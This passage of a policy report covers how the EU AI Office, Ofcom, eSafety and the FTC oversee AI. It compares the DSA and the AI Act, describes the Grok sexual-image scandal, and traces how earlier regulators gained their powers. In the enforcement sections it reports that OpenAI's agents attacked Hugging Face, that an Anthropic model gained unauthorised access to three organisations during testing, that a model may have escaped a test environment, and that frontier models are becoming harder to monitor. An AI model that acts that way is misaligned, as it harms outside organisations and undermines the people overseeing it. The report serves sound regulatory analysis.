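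Published counts of the AI Office's staff differ. The Commission's page gives a figure of more than 125. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). At the end of July an official said it had 145, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models.

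The totals are compatible, since "more than 125" is a minimum and the page may be older. The counts for the safety unit differ by a few people, which turnover could explain. The two enforcement units had 72 people in the July figures, half of the office. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement, which fits either unit alone but not both.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office's new enforcement tasks. In July these posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, and the Commission does not appear to have announced funding for them since. If all 38 people joined the two enforcement units, those units would have 110 staff. Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups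 warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

Outside experts can fill part of the gap. In June the Commission appointed a 60-member Scientific Panel to advise on models and their risks, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The panel can help officials interpret test results, but the officials still have to run the case.

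The size of the DSA teams is harder to establish. Christoph wrote that they had access to a larger staff than the AI Office, but gave no figure.

### The fine on X

The DSA teams have had three more years of enforcement than the AI Office. The DSA's strictest duties began to apply to very large platforms in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million, the first fine under the DSA.

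The decision concerned transparency rather than particular posts. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were authentic, that its public ad archive was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers who wanted to study public data. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the law, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

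To build this case, officials had to show that legally required systems did not work, then negotiate how to fix them. The AI Office will need the same skills if a developer's safety procedures exist mainly on paper. But the case took about two and a half years from the start of proceedings to the approved plan. X remained recognisably the same service in that time, whereas a frontier developer might have replaced its model several times.

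Christoph argues that other platforms took the DSA more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings, even though none of the first proceedings led to a fine within a year.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the search equivalent of a very large online platform. This brought a frontier developer's main product under the DSA's strictest rules. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) cites OpenAI's report of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, compared with the threshold of 45 million. That number covers only people who use ChatGPT's search function, so the chatbot has more users in total.

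Vermeulen and Lemoine, who work for a technology law consultancy, had argued for this classification in 2023. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT was about to gain that ability. OpenAI did not resist the label, and had treated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Act's general rules in its transparency reports since 2024.

The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead, but Stan (2026) explains a drawback in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. Platform law protects companies from liability for material their users upload. Applying it to a chatbot would imply that the model's answers are somebody else's content, which OpenAI could have argued in its defence.

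The search label leaves it unclear whether the DSA covers ordinary conversation. The DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the same person goes on to discuss whom to vote for, even though misinformation could easily enter that conversation. The Commission set a precedent for dividing a service this way when it designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages.

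Vermeulen and Lemoine see two ways the DSA could still reach the chat function. OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and from "related systems", and the chat function may be one of those. Even if it isn't, the choice of training data and the way the model ranks its output affect what people see when they search, so OpenAI may have to examine the model's design anyway. This second argument would bring the DSA teams closer to a frontier model than their work on social networks has. The Commission has not publicly committed to either argument.

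The new duties begin in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. They start four months after the Commission notifies the company, rather than four months after the announcement, which would be 31 December 2026. Until the new duties begin, ChatGPT has only the general duties of a search engine.

From January, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks of its service, pay for independent audits and publish an archive of its advertisements. Approved researchers will also have a legal right to data for studying those risks, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, already uses the DSA's right of access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. But the data from OpenAI will concern the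 risks the DSA covers, which are mostly not those of frontier AI.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The DSA and the AI Act both require companies to assess "systemic risk". In the DSA, the term covers harms that a service can cause because so many people use it, while in the AI Act it covers harms that a model can cause because it is so capable.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
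| Who must assess the risk | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users, once designated | Providers of models that reach a set level of capability or that the Commission designates |
| Where the risk comes from | The design and use of a service | The model's most advanced capabilities |
| Main examples | Illegal content; harm to minors, well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security | Biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation |

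The AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that can spread at scale, while the DSA lists categories of harm without defining the term. The AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The four examples in the table's last column come from Commission guidance, according to The Next Web.

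Suppose a chatbot on a very large platform encourages thousands of teenagers to hurt themselves. This is a systemic risk under the DSA even if the underlying model is small and old, but it would not obviously fit any of the AI Act's four main examples of systemic risk. Now suppose a frontier model gives one trained biologist the missing step for a weapon. The AI Act requires the model's provider to assess that danger, but a DSA assessment could miss it. Public security is on the DSA's list of risks, but platforms mostly study how material spreads among large numbers of people, and only the biologist would see the answer.

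The two meanings of systemic risk overlap most on manipulation. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives negative effects on democratic processes as an example of systemic risk under the AI Act. DSA officials have studied election risks on social networks for years, so their experience should help the AI Office with such risks. It would help less with an incident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

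### What the omnibus moved to the AI Office

The EU's digital omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, gives the AI Office more contact with the services the DSA teams supervise. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026.

Under the original AI Act, the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems, the Act's term for finished products. Marcelin explains that the proposal would put AI systems under the AI Office's supervision if they are built into very large platforms or search engines, or if they run on a general-purpose model from the same provider. Marcelin and Christoph both described the text before legislators had finalized it, so the final law may contain exceptions they do not mention.

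ChatGPT appears to fit both descriptions, because it includes a designated search engine and runs on OpenAI's own models. The AI Office could therefore supervise conversations that the DSA designation may leave out. For an ordinary chatbot, however, its role would be limited mainly to checking compliance with the AI Act's transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Those rules are meant to ensure that people know when they are talking to a machine, and they require providers to mark AI-made text, sound and images so that software can detect them.

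These rules cover the same deepfakes that content-harm regulators deal with, and they will bring more of that work into the AI Office. Christoph's warning about added duties and too few staff applies here. But the omnibus eases the pressure for a while by delaying most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers and had found the office very cooperative until then.

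Virkkunen confirmed the requests that week in an interview for Euractiv's article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how some of the most advanced developers prevented people or an AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. More than 30 firms received separate questions about copyright.

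The office also set up channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models. The whistleblower channel could be especially valuable for models that a developer uses only internally.

In September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

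By 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The questions covered the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. The AI Office had already looked at documents the two companies volunteered and considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

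According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission then asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A DSA official would recognise the first three questions from other investigations, but the answer to the last one requires knowledge of how models reason.

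The Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Proceedings in December would come about four months after the powers took effect, close to the gap between the start of the DSA's duties and the opening of the case against X.

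Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes from a test environment, since the Act exempts research activities. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report offers one possible answer, that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. If a court rejected that reasoning, the AI Act could do as little about such incidents as the content laws in Britain and Australia.

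### Evidence of transfer between the teams

The Commission's early steps under the AI Act resemble its approach under the DSA, but this does not prove that one team learned from the other, since most regulators begin by asking for documents. The Commission does not appear to have announced a joint case team or published figures on how many officials have moved from DSA work to the AI Office.

The European Commission created the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency for the DSA but also lists it as a member of the AI Board, where national governments coordinate their enforcement of the AI Act. This is a smaller sign of shared work, though Marcelin's description of the board's membership does not include the centre. The centre's specialists study the algorithms that platforms use to recommend and moderate content. Some of their methods could help test a model for manipulation, but the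 board only advises.

The DSA teams and the AI Office are also increasingly dealing with the same subjects. Prabhat Agarwal, who is in charge of the DSA's societal side, named generative AI as a key issue for enforcement in 2026 (Brandstätter, 2026, *GenAI, design features are key for 2026 DSA enforcement, commission official says*). This may increase demand for expertise in the opposite direction, from the AI Office to the DSA teams, whose current cases include the one over Grok.

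ChatGPT should provide better evidence in 2027, when OpenAI will send the DSA teams a risk assessment for its search engine while answering the AI Office's questions about its models. There would be a real transfer if AI Office engineers helped the DSA teams check OpenAI's claims, or if the two groups commissioned a single set of tests, but not if each group only ran its own inquiry.

### Advantages and costs of a shared department

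A shared department lets officials compare what a company tells each of their teams. OpenAI might assure the DSA teams that ChatGPT reliably refuses to give teenagers advice on self-harm, while its own test results, held by the AI Office, show that long conversations weaken the model's safeguards. Separate agencies could also find the contradiction, but they would first need an agreement on exchanging confidential information, as eSafety and the Australian AI Safety Institute would.

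In theory, a single department can also be simpler for companies, because a developer can explain a new product once and learn early if the two laws require different things. Large companies have enough lawyers to manage without this, so the benefit may be greater for a smaller developer such as France's Mistral.

The same arrangement makes the AI Office compete with the DSA teams for staff, since both need people who understand algorithms and can write decisions that will survive in court. Within the AI Office, the enforcement units also compete with the four units that work mainly on research, innovation and uses of AI. The Commission's published figures do not show that content cases have taken staff from the safety unit, but they are not detailed enough to rule it out.

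DG CONNECT also has a stake in the industry's success. It wants Europe to become "a leading continent in AI innovation" and says it works to "support, fund and regulate" digital technologies (European Commission, *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*). In June the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of the engineering company Siemens, as its adviser on industrial AI. The choice drew criticism over conflicts of interest (Haeck, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*).

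This conflict is less direct for frontier models than it appears, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. A department that wants European AI to succeed has little commercial reason to be lenient with OpenAI, but it could be tempted to be lenient with Mistral. American companies can also portray any decision against them as protectionism.

Political exposure is a more serious drawback. Unlike Ofcom, the Commission is a political body that negotiates with foreign governments and proposes laws as well as enforcing them. In November it was trying to win American support for a global agreement on AI while its officials questioned two American developers about their agents, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Someone who wants the agreement may prefer to delay the investigation. American anger over the DSA's treatment of speech could also affect decisions about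 frontier models, since Virkkunen is responsible for both.

*It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), from the think tank Bruegel, argued that the Commission cannot be both a political body and a credible watchdog. But when Bruegel (2026) examined the laws separately, it recommended an independent agency only for the DSA and found that separation might not suit the AI Act at present. A related Bruegel commentary explains that the DSA faces intense pressure over free speech and that its rules are stable enough for an outside agency to apply. The AI Act's rules are less settled, as the omnibus shows. Bruegel's plan would free the DSA teams from political control but leave the AI Office under it, and the two would no longer share a department.

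Kai Zenner, who runs the office of a member of the European Parliament, and Maria Koomen, an independent analyst, have proposed a Digital Enforcement Agency. They want it to streamline enforcement of the DSA, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, work that more than 300 EU and national bodies now share, according to Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026). An agency that enforced all three laws could keep the DSA teams and the AI Office together and move both further from the Commission's diplomacy. But the EU would have to create it by legislation, and the AI Office's first decisions about OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to come much sooner.

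## How regulators handled the Grok sexual-image scandal

In January 2026 the FTC, Ofcom, eSafety and the European Commission all faced the problem of X users getting Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs to undress the people in them and post the results publicly. Several regulators acted within weeks, and X changed the product within days. But by early December, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had found that X broke the law.

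### What Grok did on X

X users could reply to somebody's photograph, tag Grok's account and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. X introduced a feature for editing real photographs on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent. Interest surged two days later, when Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reported that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

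Most of the people shown were not famous. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, identified public figures in only 6 percent of images. In some threads, a teenager posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, and Grok complied when men then asked it to put her in a bikini or a sexual pose.

Three groups estimated the scale of the scandal. The most quoted figures, three million sexualised images and 23,000 of children, come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

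| Source | Images examined | How they were classified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | Google's Gemini model, with 100 images checked by hand | 53% showed someone in minimal clothing |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis | 65% were sexualised; 101 images were sexualised images of children |
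| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated from its sample to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period. Its total for children is based on 101 pictures, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The group also counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so not all of the three million images it counted were illegal. Bouchaud manually checked the images that seemed to show people aged 18 or younger and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing. That is a lower rate than the Center's, but Bouchaud's period began before the editing feature existed. All three counts still show abuse on a very large scale.

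The researchers could make these counts because Grok posted its images publicly. They had no comparable way to count what people made privately in Grok's own app or on its website.

### The first responses

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, a week after the feature launched, and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X met the deadline, and Ofcom (2026) announced a formal investigation on 12 January. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened its own case. Opening the case also took away national EU regulators' powers to act on the same suspected breaches, as the law firm RPC explains in *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

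| Authority | Start of formal investigation | Days after launch | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | 14 | X's duties on illegal content and child safety |
| California's attorney general | 14 January | 16 | xAI's compliance with state law |
| European Commission | 26 January | 28 | X's assessment of the risks from adding Grok |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | 3 February | 36 | Use of personal data in developing and running Grok, and its safeguards |
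| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | 17 February | 50 | X's use of personal data |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and dozens of other state attorneys general wrote to the company later that month. The attorneys general could use existing state laws, while the FTC had to wait until May to enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The FTC sent X a reminder letter more than four months after the images spread, and does not appear to have announced an investigation of the images under its older powers.

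In early January, TechSpot listed Australia among the countries investigating Grok. Australia's eSafety could order the removal of images without proving that X's whole system was at fault. Such an order helps the person pictured but does not stop users from asking the chatbot for more images. eSafety does not appear to have obtained a penalty against X or xAI over the scandal.

### Ofcom's case

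Ofcom sent X legally binding information requests the week after opening its investigation. It needed to know whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images, updated that assessment before making significant changes to its service, and removed illegal images quickly once it knew of them.

In its February update, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. It was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. From 6 February, a new offence made it a crime to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent, but it put the responsibility on the user rather than on Grok's developer.

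Ofcom also planned to test the product directly. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that researchers would use Ofcom's own accounts and devices on X in February and March. Such an audit goes further than collecting written answers, as eSafety did with companion chatbot companies.

On 14 October, Ofcom reported in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) that unverified accounts had, in certain circumstances, been able to see pornography that X was supposed to hide behind age checks. X fixed the fault immediately after Ofcom raised it. This was Ofcom's most concrete result, but the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation.

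Ofcom then dropped the child-safety part of the case, without deciding whether X had complied, to concentrate on illegal content. It promised another update before the end of the year. As of early December, it does not appear to have published that update or a provisional notice of contravention, which would set out its case against X.

### The Commission's case and the ban on nudification tools

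The European Commission's investigation is closer to frontier oversight. Under the Digital Services Act, X must send the Commission a risk assessment before it introduces functions with a critical impact on its risks. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), officials will examine whether X did so for Grok.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined three annual assessment reports from X and found that none assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a "related system". If the Commission adopted that reading, it would also have a stronger argument for examining ChatGPT's ordinary conversations alongside its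 search function.

The Grok case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. That day, the Commission published preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026), in proceedings it had opened in April 2024. At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive in about September 2028. The Grok case could move faster because it concerns a single feature and the Commission already knows X well, but American pressure over the Digital Services Act could slow it.

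EU legislators passed a ban on nudification tools before the Commission finished its investigation. They added it to the digital omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed before the scandal. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that the omnibus was signed on 8 July. The ban began to apply on 2 December.

Besides tools built to undress people, the ban covers AI systems put on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent them from generating nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). This second category matters most for a general-purpose chatbot such as Grok. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards. Fines can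 reach €35 million or 7 percent of global turnover, Euronews (2026) reported in May, and national authorities can remove unsafe products from the market.

Officials enforcing the rule on safeguards will have to decide whether a company's measures were reasonable, and they can do that well only by testing them. The omnibus appears to give the AI Office this job for Grok, which fits the same descriptions as ChatGPT. The office would gain practice checking a frontier developer's safeguards, though for a much narrower danger than a biological weapon.

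The ban had little visible effect in its first days. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms. Vergnolle doubts that new legal provisions will achieve more than vigorous enforcement of the old ones. The Grok case supports that doubt for X, but the Digital Services Act does not apply in the same way to small nudification sites that aren't part of a large platform.

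### Why X changed Grok

X made two main changes in January. On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), about 10 days after the launch, it limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January, about 16 days after the launch, it added technical restrictions on undressing real people in images.

The Commission's formal investigation began after both changes, so it cannot have caused either. The timing of Ofcom's actions fits better, since the first restriction came around its deadline for X and the second came two days after it opened its case. An article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says the company changed course under pressure from European regulators. But the company also faced other pressure in the same days. Victims were protesting on X, newspapers around the world were covering the images, India had sent X a formal notice, and Indonesia and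 Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok.

Publicity put pressure on X to make Grok safer, but a company that profits from attention may have less reason to end a scandal quickly than its critics expect. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the platform had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images.

X left Grok's separate app and website out of the January restrictions, and Conger and colleagues found that people could still generate sexual content there in private. Outsiders could not count those images, and Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal ones. Because public and legal pressure were both weakest on the app and website, the omission does not show which mattered more to X. It does show that a visible fix to one product can be poor evidence about a developer's other products. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X continues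 to host CSAM content* that a Canadian child-protection group found in September that Grok was still generating banned content.

Ofcom had its clearest effect on the age checks. It used its formal powers to find a fault in them that journalists had not made into a scandal, and X corrected the fault because Ofcom complained. Oversight of frontier AI would depend on regulators finding such faults themselves and getting companies to fix them.

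### What regulators learned about the model

The investigations have produced little public information about how xAI trained Grok, what tests it ran before release or why its safeguards failed. More has come from journalists and lawsuits. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Plaintiffs accuse xAI of omitting standard safeguards and of training its model on child sexual abuse material. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) describes one case, in which a survivor alleges that Grok used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. Musk has denied knowing of any naked images of minors produced by Grok. The plaintiffs' allegations concern the model itself, while Ofcom's case mainly concerns what X did to limit the spread of the images.

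Regulators may know more than they have published. Ofcom refused a request for X's reply to its enquiries, citing an absolute exemption in freedom of information law. Ofcom's audit with test accounts should have given its staff direct evidence of which requests Grok accepted, but such an audit cannot show what was in the training data or whether xAI's engineers had seen the problem before launch.

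The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can examine how Grok was trained, which the content regulator cannot do in this case. The ICO's investigation covers Grok's development and deployment, including whether xAI and X built in appropriate safeguards against harmful images made with personal data. But its authority depends on personal data, a limit that also applies to the FTC's model-deletion orders.

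### Due process and speed

Ofcom warned in February that such investigations typically take months, and argued that a fair process ensures its decisions are "robust, effective, and that they stick". X can afford to challenge a fine in court, and a fine that was overturned would help nobody. The law also entitles X to respond in full to Ofcom's provisional findings before the final decision.

X's right of reply explains little of the delay, because it begins with a provisional decision, and Ofcom had not issued one almost 11 months after opening the case. Most of that time went into gathering and analysing evidence. Ofcom had finished simpler cases sooner. By January 2026, less than a year after the first duties took effect, it had issued six fines, including one against an AI nudification site without proper age checks. Checking whether a site has an age gate is easier than judging whether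 a large platform's risk assessment was "suitable and sufficient". *Probe of X's Grok tests UK online safety enforcement pace* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2026) had already cited the Act's reliance on risk assessments as a reason not to expect a quick result.

The delay did limited harm in this case because X restricted the public account while Ofcom was still collecting evidence. A regulator of frontier AI could not count on a company to act before the investigation ended. Grok produced 4.4 million images over nine days, but a model could help someone build a weapon with a single correct answer, and a fine a year later would not undo the attack.

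A regulator can sometimes act first and provide a fair process afterwards. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court for an interim order blocking a site, but it considers this a major step because of the effect on free expression. A similar order against an unreleased model would not silence any existing users. The regulator could suspend the release for a few weeks on preliminary evidence, and the developer could challenge the decision in court during that time. The developer would still lose money, and perhaps its lead over competitors, if the suspension was a mistake, and a government could abuse the power to punish a company it disliked. The power should therefore be subject to quick judicial review and a short time limit, but a wrongful suspension is easier to correct than a release that has already enabled an attack.

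## How earlier regulators grew from narrow harms to broad oversight

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began by policing adulterated food and false labels. Since 1938 it has also been able to keep untested drugs off the market. The FTC, Ofcom and eSafety also started with much narrower jobs than they have now. How these regulators grew gives some guide to whether a content-harm regulator could oversee frontier AI.

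### The FDA and proof before sale

Congress passed the first national food and drug law in 1906. The Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the FDA, enforced it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*. Its chemists could test products already on sale and go to court if they found contamination or a false label. They could not demand evidence before a product went on sale, and a dangerous medicine with an accurate label was usually legal.

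By the 1930s, FDA officials wanted a stronger law. They collected products that the 1906 law allowed, according to FDA's *Part II*, an official history. These included a radium tonic that slowly killed its users, a worthless "cure" for diabetes and an eyelash dye that had permanently blinded at least one woman. A reporter called the collection "The American Chamber of Horrors". The bill to replace the old law still spent five years in Congress.

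In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, without testing the solvent, a poison related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* notes that the company's only offence was calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing ethanol. Congress passed the bill the following year, with stronger rules on drugs. Manufacturers now had to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, and the agency gained clear authority to inspect factories.

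A weakness of the 1938 law was that a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days. This matters for AI because the US framework for testing frontier models before release has a similar default. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly found the evidence inadequate, and each finding restarted the review period.

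About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. The drug never went on sale in the United States, but about 20,000 American patients had taken it in an unregulated trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The near disaster helped pass another pending bill, the Drug Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer start selling it just because the agency hadn't objected.

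Kelsey went on to head the FDA's Investigational Drugs Branch. Under the new standard, reviewers had to judge clinical trials and re-examine the drugs approved since 1938. The first review found only 12 percent of these drugs effective for all their claims, and the FDA eventually judged about a third ineffective. The agency took until 1984, more than 20 years after Congress changed the law, to complete 98 percent of the re-examination.

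FDA reviewers had an established method in controlled clinical trials, which medical researchers had been developing since the 1940s. A frontier AI regulator given the same powers today would have to enforce a standard of proof that researchers are still working out how to meet.

### The FTC from competition to privacy

The FTC's original job was to stop unfair competition. It also pursued false advertisements, on the theory that a dishonest seller takes customers from honest ones. The FTC lost on that theory in the Supreme Court in 1931, in a case about Marmola, a weight-loss remedy made of dried thyroid and laxatives. The justices accepted that the public needed protection from dangerously misleading advertisements, but found that the FTC had not proved that Marmola's had hurt any competitor. According to the FTC, they wrote that "it is hard to see" why Congress would protect "one knave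 from the unfair competition of another".

In March 1938 Congress added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to the conduct the FTC could stop (U.S. Congress, 1938). Staff could now focus on harm to consumers without having to find an injured rival. A defeat in court that exposed a gap in the law prompted the change.

The move into privacy depended much less on legislation. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, traced it to 1995, when Congress urged the FTC to look at the subject. The agency first encouraged companies to write their own privacy policies, then treated broken promises in them as deception. It settled its first internet privacy case in 1998, with the web-hosting company GeoCities. This method did not work against companies that had promised nothing. The FTC gradually brought cases based on unfairness as well, and Congress gave it specific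 duties over children's data in 1998 and financial data in 1999.

By early 2014 the FTC had filed just over 170 privacy complaints, and nearly all its cases had ended in settlements. Lawyers studied these as if they were court precedents, and Solove and Hartzog argued that the settlements worked like common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. The FTC's privacy division was small, with more than 30 people when it was created in 2006 and about 45 when Solove and Hartzog wrote.

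Through these settlements, a few dozen lawyers changed the behaviour of much of American business. But because the cases settled, judges seldom tested the agency's reading of the law. Companies will often accept a privacy programme and regular audits to avoid a lawsuit, but a developer ordered to stop training its next model would have far more to lose and would probably challenge the order in court.

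### Ofcom and eSafety

Parliament set up Ofcom under a 2002 Act to bring telecoms, broadcasting and radio spectrum under one regulator. It later extended Ofcom's remit to post, and in November 2020 Ofcom began to regulate video-sharing platforms based in Britain. That year the government also chose Ofcom to enforce the planned online safety law. The death in 2017 of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of self-harm material online, strongly influenced the debate, although no single disaster led to the decision.

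The National Audit Office's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023) describes in unusual detail how Ofcom prepared to regulate online safety. In July 2020 Ofcom estimated that it would need almost 350 extra staff, more than a third of its existing workforce. By March 2023, seven months before the bill became law, it had 346 people working on online safety and expected to need more than 450. The government let it pay for this with receipts from radio spectrum licences that would otherwise have gone to the Treasury. Ofcom expected to spend £169 million by March 2025 and to recover its costs from fees on the industry.

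Ofcom used lessons from video-sharing platforms to create a supervision unit, which would manage relationships with the 20 or so largest and riskiest services. Other parts of the job were new. The law would cover more than 100,000 services, most of them based abroad and unfamiliar with Ofcom, so staff needed automated systems to monitor them. Companies appreciated Ofcom's early contact, but some complained about the effort needed to answer its requests for information.

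The year to March 2026 was the first in which Ofcom had its full online safety powers, according to *The Office of Communications Annual Report and Accounts* (2026). Ofcom opened investigations into nearly 100 services and imposed 18 fines. This was about five years after the government chose it to regulate online safety, even though it had funding and had started hiring early.

Australia expanded its regulator in smaller steps. The office opened in 2015 as the Children's eSafety Commissioner, mainly to get material that cyberbullied children taken down. Parliament extended its role to all Australians in 2017 and added civil penalties for sharing intimate images without consent in 2018. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed part of a massacre at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and within three weeks Australia's Parliament passed a law that let the commissioner notify platforms that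 they were hosting violent material. The Online Safety Act 2021 extended the commissioner's role to serious abuse of adults and introduced mandatory codes for whole sections of the industry.

Each step gave eSafety time to learn before the next, but the government did not quadruple the agency's base budget until 2023, two years after Parliament passed the broadest of these laws.

### The FTC's defeat over children's advertising

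Trying to protect children can damage a regulator, even though the cause is popular. In 1978 the FTC proposed to ban all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand what an advertisement is for. It also proposed to ban advertisements to older children for the sugary foods most likely to cause tooth decay, and to make companies pay for nutritional messages to balance advertisements for other sugary foods. In *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, Beales (2004), then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, described the result as "toxic to the Commission as an institution".

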